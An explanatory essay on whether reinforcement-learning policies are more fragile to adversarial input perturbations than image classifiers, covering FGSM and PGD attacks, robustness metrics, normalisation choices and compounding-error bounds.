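# Are Sequential Decision Policies More Fragile to Input Perturbations than Classifiers?

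## What is being compared: classifiers, policies and small input changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. Researchers first found the problem in image classifiers, which can give a different label to a picture that looks unchanged to a person. They later found the same weakness in neural networks that play games or control robots. Such a network is called a policy because it maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy acts many times in a row, and each action affects what it observes next, so it seems natural to expect policies to be more fragile than classifiers.

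The evidence only partly supports that expectation. Some standard game-playing policies switch actions under input changes so small that a comparable image classifier mostly keeps its labels. But this gap appears in single decisions, before errors can accumulate, which suggests that it comes more from how the networks were trained than from the length of the task. Over a whole run, small input changes can do far more damage than one wrong label, or no damage at all. No general result shows that policies are more fragile than classifiers, and the answer depends a lot on what one measures.

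### A photograph and a game of Pong

CIFAR-10, a standard test set for classifiers, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Yuan, He and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Given an image of a ship, a classifier returns one label, such as "ship" or, if it errs, "truck". The label does not affect which image comes next, and the classifier's score is the share of images it labels correctly.

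In the Atari game Pong, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball back. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their policies the last four frames of the game as input, converted to greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and with brightness rescaled from 0 to 1. Some of these policies were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates a Q-value for each available action, which is the return expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

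The state is the full condition of the game at one moment, meaning where the ball and both paddles are and how they are moving. The observation is what the policy receives, here the four frames. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The policy responds with an action, the game moves to a new state, and the player receives a reward, which in Pong is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The return is the total reward over a run, so the return for a game of Pong is between −21 and +21.

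Most of the theory counts later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ, the return from the present step onwards is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the task is effectively a single step. Experimenters often report scores without discounting, as Huang and colleagues did.

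### The budget and the standard attacks

The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the input change. In most experiments it is the furthest that any one pixel or sensor value may move:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a policy, the perturbation budget ε normally applies separately at each step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines it this way. An attacker can therefore alter 1,000 inputs by up to ε each when a policy makes 1,000 decisions, compared with one image for a classifier.

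The simplest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Training a classifier means lowering a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives little probability to the right label y for the image x. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Every pixel then moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

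$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose the output were a plain weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, so the effect can grow with the number of inputs while the change to each pixel stays invisible. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. (A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and a stack of four Pong frames contains 28,224, so an identical ε need not be an identical handicap for the two networks.)

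A policy's inputs have no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues, in the first attacks of this kind on Atari policies, treated the action that the policy itself rated highest as the correct one. A DQN always takes its top-valued action, so most tiny input changes do not alter its choice, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack on DQNs, the team therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which converts any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. In one of their Pong examples, the policy misses the ball even though the perturbation is so small that rounding to 256 brightness levels would remove it.

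Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. After each step of size α the attacker pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here Π stands for the pulling back. Repeating the step makes the attack noticeably stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. It correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images perturbed by FGSM and 45.8% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). A failed attack is only weak evidence of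 robustness, because a better one may succeed, so a fair comparison of classifiers and policies has to use equally strong attacks on both.

Both attacks, as given above, are untargeted, meaning that any wrong output counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the output in advance, say "truck", and lowers the loss for that label, which changes the plus sign in the FGSM formula to a minus. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions. Yuan and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are easier because they have more ways to succeed. For a policy, the choice of target also affects how much damage the attack does, because some wrong actions are harmless and others lose the game.

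### Changing the observation and changing the world

These attacks change what the policy observes but not the environment itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalize this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The policy acts on an altered state ν(s), but the environment transitions from the true state s. They give the example of a car with an error in its GPS position, which plans its route from the wrong place and may hit a wall.

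An attacker can also change the environment itself. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) did this in the cooking game Overcooked by putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, before the run began. The policy then observes the kitchen accurately, but the kitchen is unfamiliar. Wang and Liu measured the size of the change by counting these alterations, and there is no obvious way to convert that count into an ε. Other researchers change the physics, such as the mass of a robot's parts, or add an opponent who acts in the same environment. Some of them also call their subject "robust reinforcement learning", which *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes from robustness to altered observations.

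The comparison with classifiers is most direct for altered observations, because the attacker changes the input to both models. A sticker on a road sign falls between altering the observation and altering the environment, since it physically changes the sign but affects the car only through its camera.

### Classification as a one-step task

A classifier is a policy that runs for a single step. The image is the state, the labels are the actions, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. If each wrong label has a loss of 1, the classifier's error rate equals the policy's expected loss, as Dudík, Langford and Li note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). Tasks of this type are called contextual bandits, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the special case where actions have no effect on the state of the world. In *Examining Policy Entropy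 of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (2022), Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster turned CIFAR-10 into such a task, with a reward of 1 for the right label and −1/9 for any of the nine wrong ones, so that random guessing earns 0 on average and a perfect classifier earns 1.

With both models written as policies, one theorem can cover both. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss of return under the worst observation attack is at most αD. The quantity D is the largest change in action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch), and

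$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. At γ = 0, the classifier's case, α is just 2R_max. At γ = 0.99 it is 9,901 times as large. This is a ceiling on the damage and no forecast of it, and a real task may sit far below the ceiling. It does pull two possible sources of fragility apart, though: D reflects how easily the network's output shifts, and the factor in γ reflects how far ahead the rewards of the task reach.

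The one-step case leaves out an attacker who adapts. Someone attacking a policy can watch what it does and choose the next perturbation accordingly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one problem this causes. Adding random noise to a classifier's input yields a provable guarantee, but the proof assumes that the perturbed inputs follow a noise distribution of known shape. That assumption fails once the second perturbation can depend on the outcome of the first step.

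The one-step case also lets researchers change the training method while keeping the task the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same six-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with ordinary supervised learning and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right label. Under PGD, the supervised network kept 5% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning network kept 56%. We would expect the opposite if reinforcement learning itself made networks fragile. However, the 56% figure overstates the network's robustness. PGD did badly because the gradients had become small and erratic, and perturbations computed on the supervised network still fooled the reinforcement-learning network.

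### Three meanings of "more fragile"

"More fragile" can mean that a smaller input change is enough to alter one decision. For policies, the usual measure is the action change rate, the share of decisions in which perturbing the input changes the action. Sun and colleagues made a closely related comparison between a DQN trained on Pong and a CIFAR-10 classifier of similar architecture. They ran a 100-step targeted PGD attack with ε = 0.005, barely more than one brightness level. The attack produced the chosen action every time on the DQN and the chosen label 15% of the time on the classifier. Compounding cannot explain the difference, since each attempt concerns a single input. Sun and colleagues' main explanation is the training loss. A classifier's loss rewards a wide margin between the right label and the others, whereas a DQN's loss rewards accurate values, even if they are close together.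 This explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers one game and one set of images, so the size of the gap may well not be typical.

"More fragile" can also mean that the same input change does more damage over a whole run. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues stress in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that an attack on a policy targets long-term reward, whereas an attack on a classifier targets one prediction. In their example, a policy on open ground can lose nearly all the information in its observation and recover later, but the same loss on a narrow bridge makes the crossing virtually impossible. An attacker can exploit this by steering the policy towards a trap instead of spoiling each action separately, an option that does not exist against a classifier.

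If a perturbation flips 1% of decisions, independently of one another, a classifier loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, but a policy that needs 100 correct decisions in a row completes only 37% of its runs. Most tasks tolerate more errors than this, but some do not. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), attacks on the camera images of three surgical robot policies cut task success by 63% to 67% on average, while random noise had little effect. The attacks affected suturing more than the removal of damaged tissue, because a small error in direction is enough to misalign the needle.

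Finally, the question may be whether the complete system fails more often in use. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that use altered stop signs to defeat a car's object detector. The best of them succeeded against the detector 71.2% of the time. In simulated drives at 25 to 35 miles per hour, the car never once ran past the stop line. Here the many steps worked in the car's favour, since it had repeated chances to detect the sign before it needed to brake. (The result holds for those attacks only: a new one, which the same team designed around the whole driving system, raised the violation rate by around 70%.)

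A policy can therefore be more fragile than a classifier in how easily its output changes but not in how much its performance drops, or the reverse. While the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle, a perturbation might change the action in many consecutive frames without affecting the score. A surgical policy's actions might be as hard to change as any classifier's labels, yet one wrong action could still ruin the operation. Even when both models get worse, 20 points of Pong score and 20 points of accuracy are different quantities, so ranking the two losses requires normalising the scores.

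## Can a loss of return be compared with a loss of accuracy?

A loss of return can be put on the same scale as a loss of accuracy, but only after someone chooses which score counts as a total loss, and that choice can change the result by a factor of two. Suppose an attack lowers a Pong policy's average score from 21 to 0. If 0 counts as a total loss, the policy has lost 100%. But a policy that scores 0 still wins as many points as it loses, and the lowest possible score is −21. If −21 counts as a total loss, the policy has lost 50%.

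Researchers have no settled convention for comparing a loss of return with a loss of accuracy. The survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) called existing metrics "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, still found no widely adopted counterpart to RobustBench, a shared benchmark for attacks on image classifiers.

### The measures in use

| Measure | Calculation | What it hides |
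|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Correct labels on perturbed images ÷ all images | How costly each wrong label is |
| Targeted success rate | Attempts that produce the attacker's chosen output ÷ all attempts | Whether that output does any harm |
| Action change rate | Decisions in which the perturbation changes the action ÷ all decisions | How much each change matters |
| Return under attack | Mean total reward over attacked runs | The range of possible scores, and rare disasters |
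| Normalised loss of return | (Clean − attacked return) ÷ (clean return − floor) | How good the policy was to begin with |
| Task success rate | Runs that reach the goal ÷ all runs | Near misses and partial damage |
| Certified accuracy | Images whose label is provably right under every allowed perturbation ÷ all images | Images that are safe but that the proof cannot cover |
| Action certification rate | Decisions that provably no allowed perturbation can change ÷ all decisions | Whether the remaining decisions matter |

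Even the action change rate can be measured in more than one way. The sound method is to give the policy the clean and perturbed versions of the same observation and compare the two actions. Comparing step 50 of an attacked run with step 50 of a clean run inflates the count, because by then the policy may be in a different situation and responding to it sensibly. Continuous actions, such as motor torques, also need a threshold, since almost any perturbation shifts them a little. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one for that reason. *PGN* (2023) instead reports the share of actions that stay the same, and treats a high share as a strength of the attack, because an observer is unlikely to notice anything if most actions look normal while the return falls.

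Task success rates depend on the threshold for success. *RAT* (2024) scores attacks on simulated robot arms by whether an object ends up within a set distance of its goal. If that distance were 5 cm, a run that ended 4.9 cm away would succeed and one that ended 5.1 cm away would fail. A slight disturbance could therefore reduce the success rate from 100% to 0%, while a large one might not change it.

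Conversely, a mean return can hide a rare but severe failure. If nineteen of twenty runs earn the full return and one earns nothing, the mean falls by only 5%, even if the failed run was a crash. Mohan and colleagues therefore include conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst runs, among the metrics in their software.

### Certified scores

A score under attack is an optimistic estimate of the worst case, while certification gives a pessimistic one. A verification algorithm passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and an upper bound for each output. If the correct label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label.

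Certifying individual outputs is enough to certify a classifier's accuracy, because accuracy is just the share of right labels. A policy's return also depends on what the environment does next. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues, who reported action certification rates for their Atari agents, considered a certified return impossible for most tasks. Pong was an exception, because one of their agents had every action in its test runs certified, so no perturbation within the budget could have changed its return in those runs.

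Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, tried to estimate the worst-case return. At each step they list the actions that an allowed perturbation might produce. If the bounds on three Q-values are 5 to 7, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3, the first two actions are possible, but the third is not, because its highest value is below the first action's lowest. Following every possible sequence of actions gives an "absolute" worst-case return, but two possible actions at each of 80 steps make 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴. Their shortcut, the greedy worst-case return, comes from a single run that always takes the possible action with the lowest Q-value. On the first 80 frames of the road-crossing game Freeway, the shortcut agreed with the full search at three perturbation budgets. At two others it agreed in 37 of 40 runs and gave too high a return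 in the other three.

These measures can give very different results for the same agent. In the game RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues tested a robustly trained DQN with ε = 1/255. It had 60.2% of its actions certified and kept 44,300 of its 45,870 points under a PGD attack, but its greedy worst-case return was 0. Either the attack missed the most damaging perturbations, or the bounds are so loose that they include actions no perturbation could produce. A low certification rate is therefore weak evidence of fragility. Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent, for example, had none of its actions certified but still scored a perfect 21 under attack.

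### The choice of floor

A normalised loss puts return and accuracy into the same formula:

$$L = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here R is the score and R_floor is the score that counts as total failure. The floor could be zero, the lowest possible score, or the score of random guessing or random play. If the floor is the lowest possible score, which is −21 in Pong, the Pong policy that fell from 21 to 0 has L = 21/42, or 0.5.

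Many papers divide by the clean score instead, which quietly sets the floor at zero. Guo and colleagues use a variant:

$$\frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{|R_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

When Zhang and colleagues attacked standard DQNs with ε = 1/255, scores fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible score in each game. The formula gives a drop of 1.91 for Pong and 0.97 for Freeway. So the mean drop of 1.034 that Guo and colleagues report over 26 Atari games does not mean that the agents lost everything.

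Negative scores make percentage losses even harder to interpret. In Reacher, a simulated arm task, one of Zhang and colleagues' standard agents went from −4.37 to −27.87 under attack, a loss of 538% relative to the size of the clean score. Reacher also has no obvious worst score, so any choice of floor is a judgement call. Mohan and colleagues also set the floor at zero in effect, because they divide the area under the curve of return against ε by the area for the clean agent. One of their agents, paired with a defence that clips unusual observations, scored −16.7 on a scale where 1 means no loss.

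A classifier's percentage loss of accuracy also depends on the chosen floor. Under PGD, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 87.3% to 45.8%, a loss of 41.5 percentage points. This is a 48% loss if the floor is zero, or 54% if the floor is the 10% that random guessing achieves. The reward scheme of Dereventsov and colleagues sets random guessing at zero, so dividing the loss by the clean score also gives 54%. Random guessing is a natural floor, but a strong attack can push accuracy below it, and the loss then exceeds 100%.

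Dividing by the clean score causes a different distortion. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy task with three states in which the best policy earns 100 without an attacker and 0 with one. A policy that acts at random earns 50 either way, because an attacker cannot change its behaviour. The random policy is therefore perfectly robust when measured by share of return lost. It is the better choice if an attack is certain and the worse one if there is none, and a reader cannot tell from the normalised loss alone which case applies.

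*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) averages performance over several budgets and divides by a fixed constant, 1,000 for control scores and 1 for success rates, instead of by each agent's own clean score. But this mixes skill with robustness. The paper's four agents had clean control scores between 859 and 943. An agent that scored 859 and lost nothing under attack would get the same mark as one that scored 943 and lost 9%. No single number can show both skill and robustness, so the results need to include the clean score, the attacked score and the floor.

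### How often one error ruins a run

If each decision goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in T decisions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

At p = 1% and T = 100, the policy has a 63% chance of making at least one error. A classifier with a 1% error rate has the same chance of getting at least one of 100 images wrong. Comparing the policy's 63% with the classifier's 1% makes the policy look 63 times as fragile only because the first figure covers 100 decisions and the second covers one.

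The share of runs with at least one error is the failure rate only if a single error is fatal. If each run has 100 decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of error, and fails only at its second error, 26% of runs fail. If runs fail only at the third error, 8% fail, and if only at the fourth, 2% do. Errors also tend to cluster, since neighbouring frames look alike. If each block of ten decisions were either entirely right or, 1% of the time, entirely wrong, the error rate per decision would still be 1%, but only about 10% of runs would contain any error.

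### The same action change rate with opposite results

In a hypothetical task, a policy makes ten decisions in a run. The first is between two doors. Behind one door, each of the nine remaining steps earns a point, and behind the other, none of them does. At each of those nine steps, the policy chooses between two buttons that do the same thing. Policy A has learned to take the door that leads to points, and policy B has wrongly learned to take the other one.

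An attack that changes only the first decision gives both policies an action change rate of 10%. A's return falls from 9 to 0, while B's rises from 0 to 9. If the attack changed one button press instead, the rate would still be 10% and neither return would change.

Policies like B do occur. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, one of Mohan and colleagues' agents scored 28% to 47% above its clean baseline under three standard attacks. They attribute this to weak training, which left the agent close to random play, so some perturbations helped it by accident. Accuracy cannot rise in this way if the attacker uses the true labels and perturbs only images the classifier gets right. The usual attack on a policy can raise its return because it pushes the policy away from its preferred action, even when that action is bad.

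### Single decisions or whole runs?

The argument for comparing single decisions is that both systems are then measured in the same unit. A DQN and a classifier both pick the option with the largest output, so the same attack with the same budget can test both, and the result does not depend on how a game awards points. Zhang and colleagues rely on this similarity when they treat a DQN's preferred action as the "correct" label and borrow methods from robust classification. Sun and colleagues also rely on it when they compare a Pong DQN with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

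Oikarinen and colleagues object that counting unchanged actions does not measure reward. One changed action early on can lead to an entirely different sequence of states, while swapping one action for an equally good one does not lower the reward. Their Pong results suggest that the count may be a poor guide to reward under stronger attacks. One agent had 100% of its actions certified at ε = 1/255 and another had 89%, but under an attack at ε = 5/255 the first agent's reward fell to −19.75 and the second kept its perfect 21.

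This objection is correct, but it applies to accuracy too. Accuracy counts mistaking a truck for a car and mistaking a truck for empty road as one error each. A better measure for single decisions would weight each change by the value it gives up, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′), where a is the original action and a′ the new one. In a one-step task, this difference is the reward lost. But nobody knows the true Q-values, and the network's estimates can be badly wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues found that one robustly trained DQN consistently overestimated the Q-values during a game of Freeway.

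The argument for comparing returns is that users care about the outcome, and only the outcome shows which errors were harmful. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, attacked policies without access to their networks. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, gradient attacks changed more actions than random noise of the same size but barely lowered the return further. Similarly, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, found that results for a car's sign detector often contradicted results for the whole driving system.

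Return depends on the task as well as the network, so a fragile network can look robust if its task tolerates errors. Guo and colleagues changed 80% of actions in continuous control tasks and 66% in Atari games, yet the mean drop in return was smaller in the control tasks (0.682) than in the Atari games (1.034). The control tasks may tolerate more errors. But the formula could also explain part of the gap, since control scores cannot fall below 0 and some Atari scores can. The threshold for counting a continuous action as changed could explain another part. These numbers therefore do not show which set of agents is more fragile.

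Comparing a policy's lost return with a classifier's changed labels does not show which network's output changes more easily or which one an attack damages more. Single decisions are the better test of how easily a network's output changes, because return also depends on the task. Return is the right measure of the damage an attack does, and the result then describes the policy and the task together.

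### Budgets, attack strength and sample size

A budget of ε per input treats each frame like one image, which is fair for single decisions but less clearly fair for whole runs. One could argue that the whole run is the input, so the attacker should have a total budget of ε for all its frames. If the budget limits Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes), spreading it evenly over 1,000 frames leaves about ε/32 for each frame.

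An attacker does not have to spread the perturbation evenly across frames, though. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack by Lin and colleagues that did as much damage as attacking every frame while altering only a quarter as many. Altering a quarter of a classifier's test images, by contrast, can lower its accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. For policies, the attack budget includes the number and timing of the attacked frames. *ARB4WM* accordingly tests attacks on every frame, on the first or second half of a run, and on every nth frame.

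Attack strength may also differ between tests of policies and tests of classifiers. Zhao and colleagues point out that a test of a classifier might involve a thousand images, while a single game can involve thousands of decisions. In 2019 this kept them from using the slowest and strongest attacks. Attacks can still be poorly chosen, even with faster computers. When Guo and colleagues automated the search for attack settings, the mean drop in Atari return was about twice what a simpler automated search had found (1.034 against 0.497).

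Scores for policies are also noisier. Accuracy on 10,000 test images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. *ARB4WM* uses 20 runs per task, so a success rate of 50% on one task has a standard error of 11 points. Returns can also vary widely between runs. One of Zhang and colleagues' RoadRunner agents averaged 44,638 points over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 7,367. Oikarinen and colleagues give a margin of ±1,380 for a similar agent, but this is the standard error of a mean over 20 runs, which implies a standard deviation of around 6,200. Zhao and colleagues suggest that results vary partly because an attack does less when it starts far from any hazard.

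Running more episodes does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between trained agents. Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 episodes, but with only six trained agents, one for each pairing of algorithm and task. Their results measure those six agents precisely but provide little evidence about others trained the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 11 agents for each setting in their main continuous-control experiments because results varied so much between training runs.

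### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Attack:** Do both models face the same kind of attack, with the same number of steps and the same access to the network? Is there a test with random noise of equal size?
2. **Budget:** Is ε on the same scale for both, and how many inputs in a run may the attacker change?
3. **Level:** Does the comparison set decisions against decisions, or outcomes against outcomes?
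4. **Scale:** Do the results give the clean score, the attacked score and the floor?
5. **Cost of errors:** Do the changed actions lower the return, or are they swaps between equally good actions?
6. **Sample:** How many separately trained networks are there, and how many runs of each?
7. **Kind of evidence:** Is the score what survived a particular attack, or a proven bound?

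## Theory of errors that build up over time

The upper bound on a policy's loss under attack rises steeply with the length of the run, and errors do grow that fast in some specially constructed tasks. Whether they grow in a given task depends mostly on whether the policy can recover from a mistake.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues extended it to cover attacks on observations and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state s, they add a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the policy. In a pixel attack, B(s) contains every image within the budget ε of the true one. As before, the attack changes only the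 observation, not the true state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker always makes the same substitution in the same state.

Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, in which the "actions" are the false observations and the reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The policy's value V(s), meaning its expected return from state s, therefore satisfies the following equation under the worst attack:

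$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it observes ŝ, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads from s to s′. The attacker minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the worst attack may do less damage now to steer the policy towards a state with lower value. When γ = 0, the second term disappears and the equation describes an attack on a classifier. For a task with few states, one can solve the equation exactly by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

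### When the bound stops saying anything

Zhang and colleagues' bound, introduced earlier, caps the loss at αD, where D is the largest possible change in action probabilities and α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), so the loss cannot exceed 2/(1−γ) and any bound above that gives no information.

| Discount factor γ | α | Range of possible values | D at which the bound becomes empty |
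|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 182 | 20 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 200 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 2,000 | 0.1% |

At γ = 0.99, the bound is therefore useless once an attack can shift action probabilities by about 1% in even one state. For a DQN, D is 0 if no allowed perturbation changes any action and 1 if a perturbation changes even one, so the bound either guarantees zero loss or is useless.

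A rough version of the argument shows why α grows so quickly. At each step, the attack can change the action with probability at most D. With γ = 0.99, the discounted number of steps (1 + γ + γ² + …) is 100. One changed action can reduce the value by at most 200, the difference between the best and worst possible values. The expected loss is at most 100 × 200 × D, or 20,000D, which is close to the theorem's 19,802D. Both the discounted number of steps and the largest loss from one changed action grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and the bound multiplies them.

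In most tasks, not every error causes the largest possible loss. In two example tasks, the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong action gives −1, γ is again 0.99, and an attack causes the wrong action 1% of the time. In the forgiving task, the policy carries on as before after a mistake, and its value falls from 100 to 98. In the unforgiving task, the first mistake drops the policy into a trap where the reward is −1 at every later step, and its value falls from 100 to about −0.5. The bound on the loss is 198 in both tasks.

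Measured against the full range of values, the forgiving task costs the policy 1% and the trap costs it 50%. A classifier with the same rewards and the same 1% of errors falls from 1 to 0.98, which is also 1% of its range. So the many steps of the forgiving task add nothing to the proportional damage. An upper bound can't distinguish these cases, so a large α doesn't mean large losses. (The bound is still useful as a reason to keep D small during training.)

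### A task in which random play beats the optimal policy

The toy task mentioned earlier has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The policy earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may make any state look like any other to the policy.

Without an attacker, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. The attacker defeats it by showing state 2 whenever the true state is 1, and state 1 whenever the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then does the wrong thing every time. With γ = 0.99, Zhang and colleagues calculate these values under attack for this policy and for three that ignore their observations:

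| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

A policy that ignores the observations and stays with probability 90% does better than random play, earning about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states.

Zhang and colleagues use this task to prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state. To earn the full 100 from state 2, a policy has to stay there at every step, and because the attacker can show it any observation, it has to stay whatever it observes. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from state 1, where random play earns 50. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends the result to teams of agents, which may also have to give up value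 in one state to gain it in another.

The same conflict arises in a single step, so it is not specific to sequential decisions. It might look specific to them because every ordinary (finite, discounted) Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state. For example, suppose an attacker can make a picture of a cat look exactly like a picture of a dog, and the reverse. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right about every cat and wrong about every dog, and one that always answers "dog" does the opposite. Guessing at random gets about half of each right, so no classifier is best on both inputs.

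Classification theory rarely has this problem because it measures average accuracy over a fixed mix of images. If 70% of the pictures show cats, "cat" is the better answer. Policies can also be scored by their average performance if we fix how often each starting state occurs. If every run of the toy task begins in state 2, "always stay" is the best policy even under attack. The theorem is therefore more a consequence of requiring one policy to be best in every state than evidence that policies are more fragile than classifiers.

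The perturbations also have to be strong enough to make states that need different actions look the same. If no perturbed observation could come from two such states, a policy could in principle choose the right action every time, just as a classifier can be fully robust if no allowed perturbation turns an input from one class into an input from another.

A policy can handle confusable observations better if it remembers earlier ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* illustrates this with a small grid that contains a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The policy is a table of states and actions rather than a neural network, and the attacker may only shift the observed position to a neighbouring cell. The policy reaches the target when undisturbed but repeatedly walks into a trap under the worst attack. A policy that also uses its past observations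 avoids the traps under the same attack, whereas a classifier given a single image has no past observations to use. The example also shows that some fragility comes from the chosen route and would remain even if a neural network read every image perfectly.

### How mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

All of this assumes an attacker who can interfere at every step. A single disturbance can also start a chain of errors that continues without an attacker, because the policy may end up in situations its training did not cover.

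The clearest theory of how errors build up concerns imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's observations as inputs and actions as labels. A classifier's test images normally come from the same source as its training images, whereas a cloned policy's own actions determine its test inputs.

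Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes how errors build up when a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The policy deviates slightly from the expert, perhaps because of a noisy sensor or too few demonstrations, and reaches a state that the expert rarely or never visited. The training data contain few or no examples of that state, so the policy is more likely to choose badly there, and the next state is even less familiar. In Santana's example, a robot that has learned to steer around obstacles misjudges a turn and enters a dead end that appears in none of its demonstrations. Researchers call the mismatch between training and test states "covariate shift" and the resulting growth in error "compounding error". A perturbed input can also cause the initial deviation.

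### The quadratic bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let p be the policy's error rate in the states that the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 p$$

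where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's.

Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do, so it visits the same states as the expert and errs at rate p. Its chance of making a mistake at some point in T steps is therefore at most Tp. Nothing is known about its behaviour after that mistake, so the proof assumes the worst case, an extra cost of 1 at every step, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives an expected extra cost of at most T²p.

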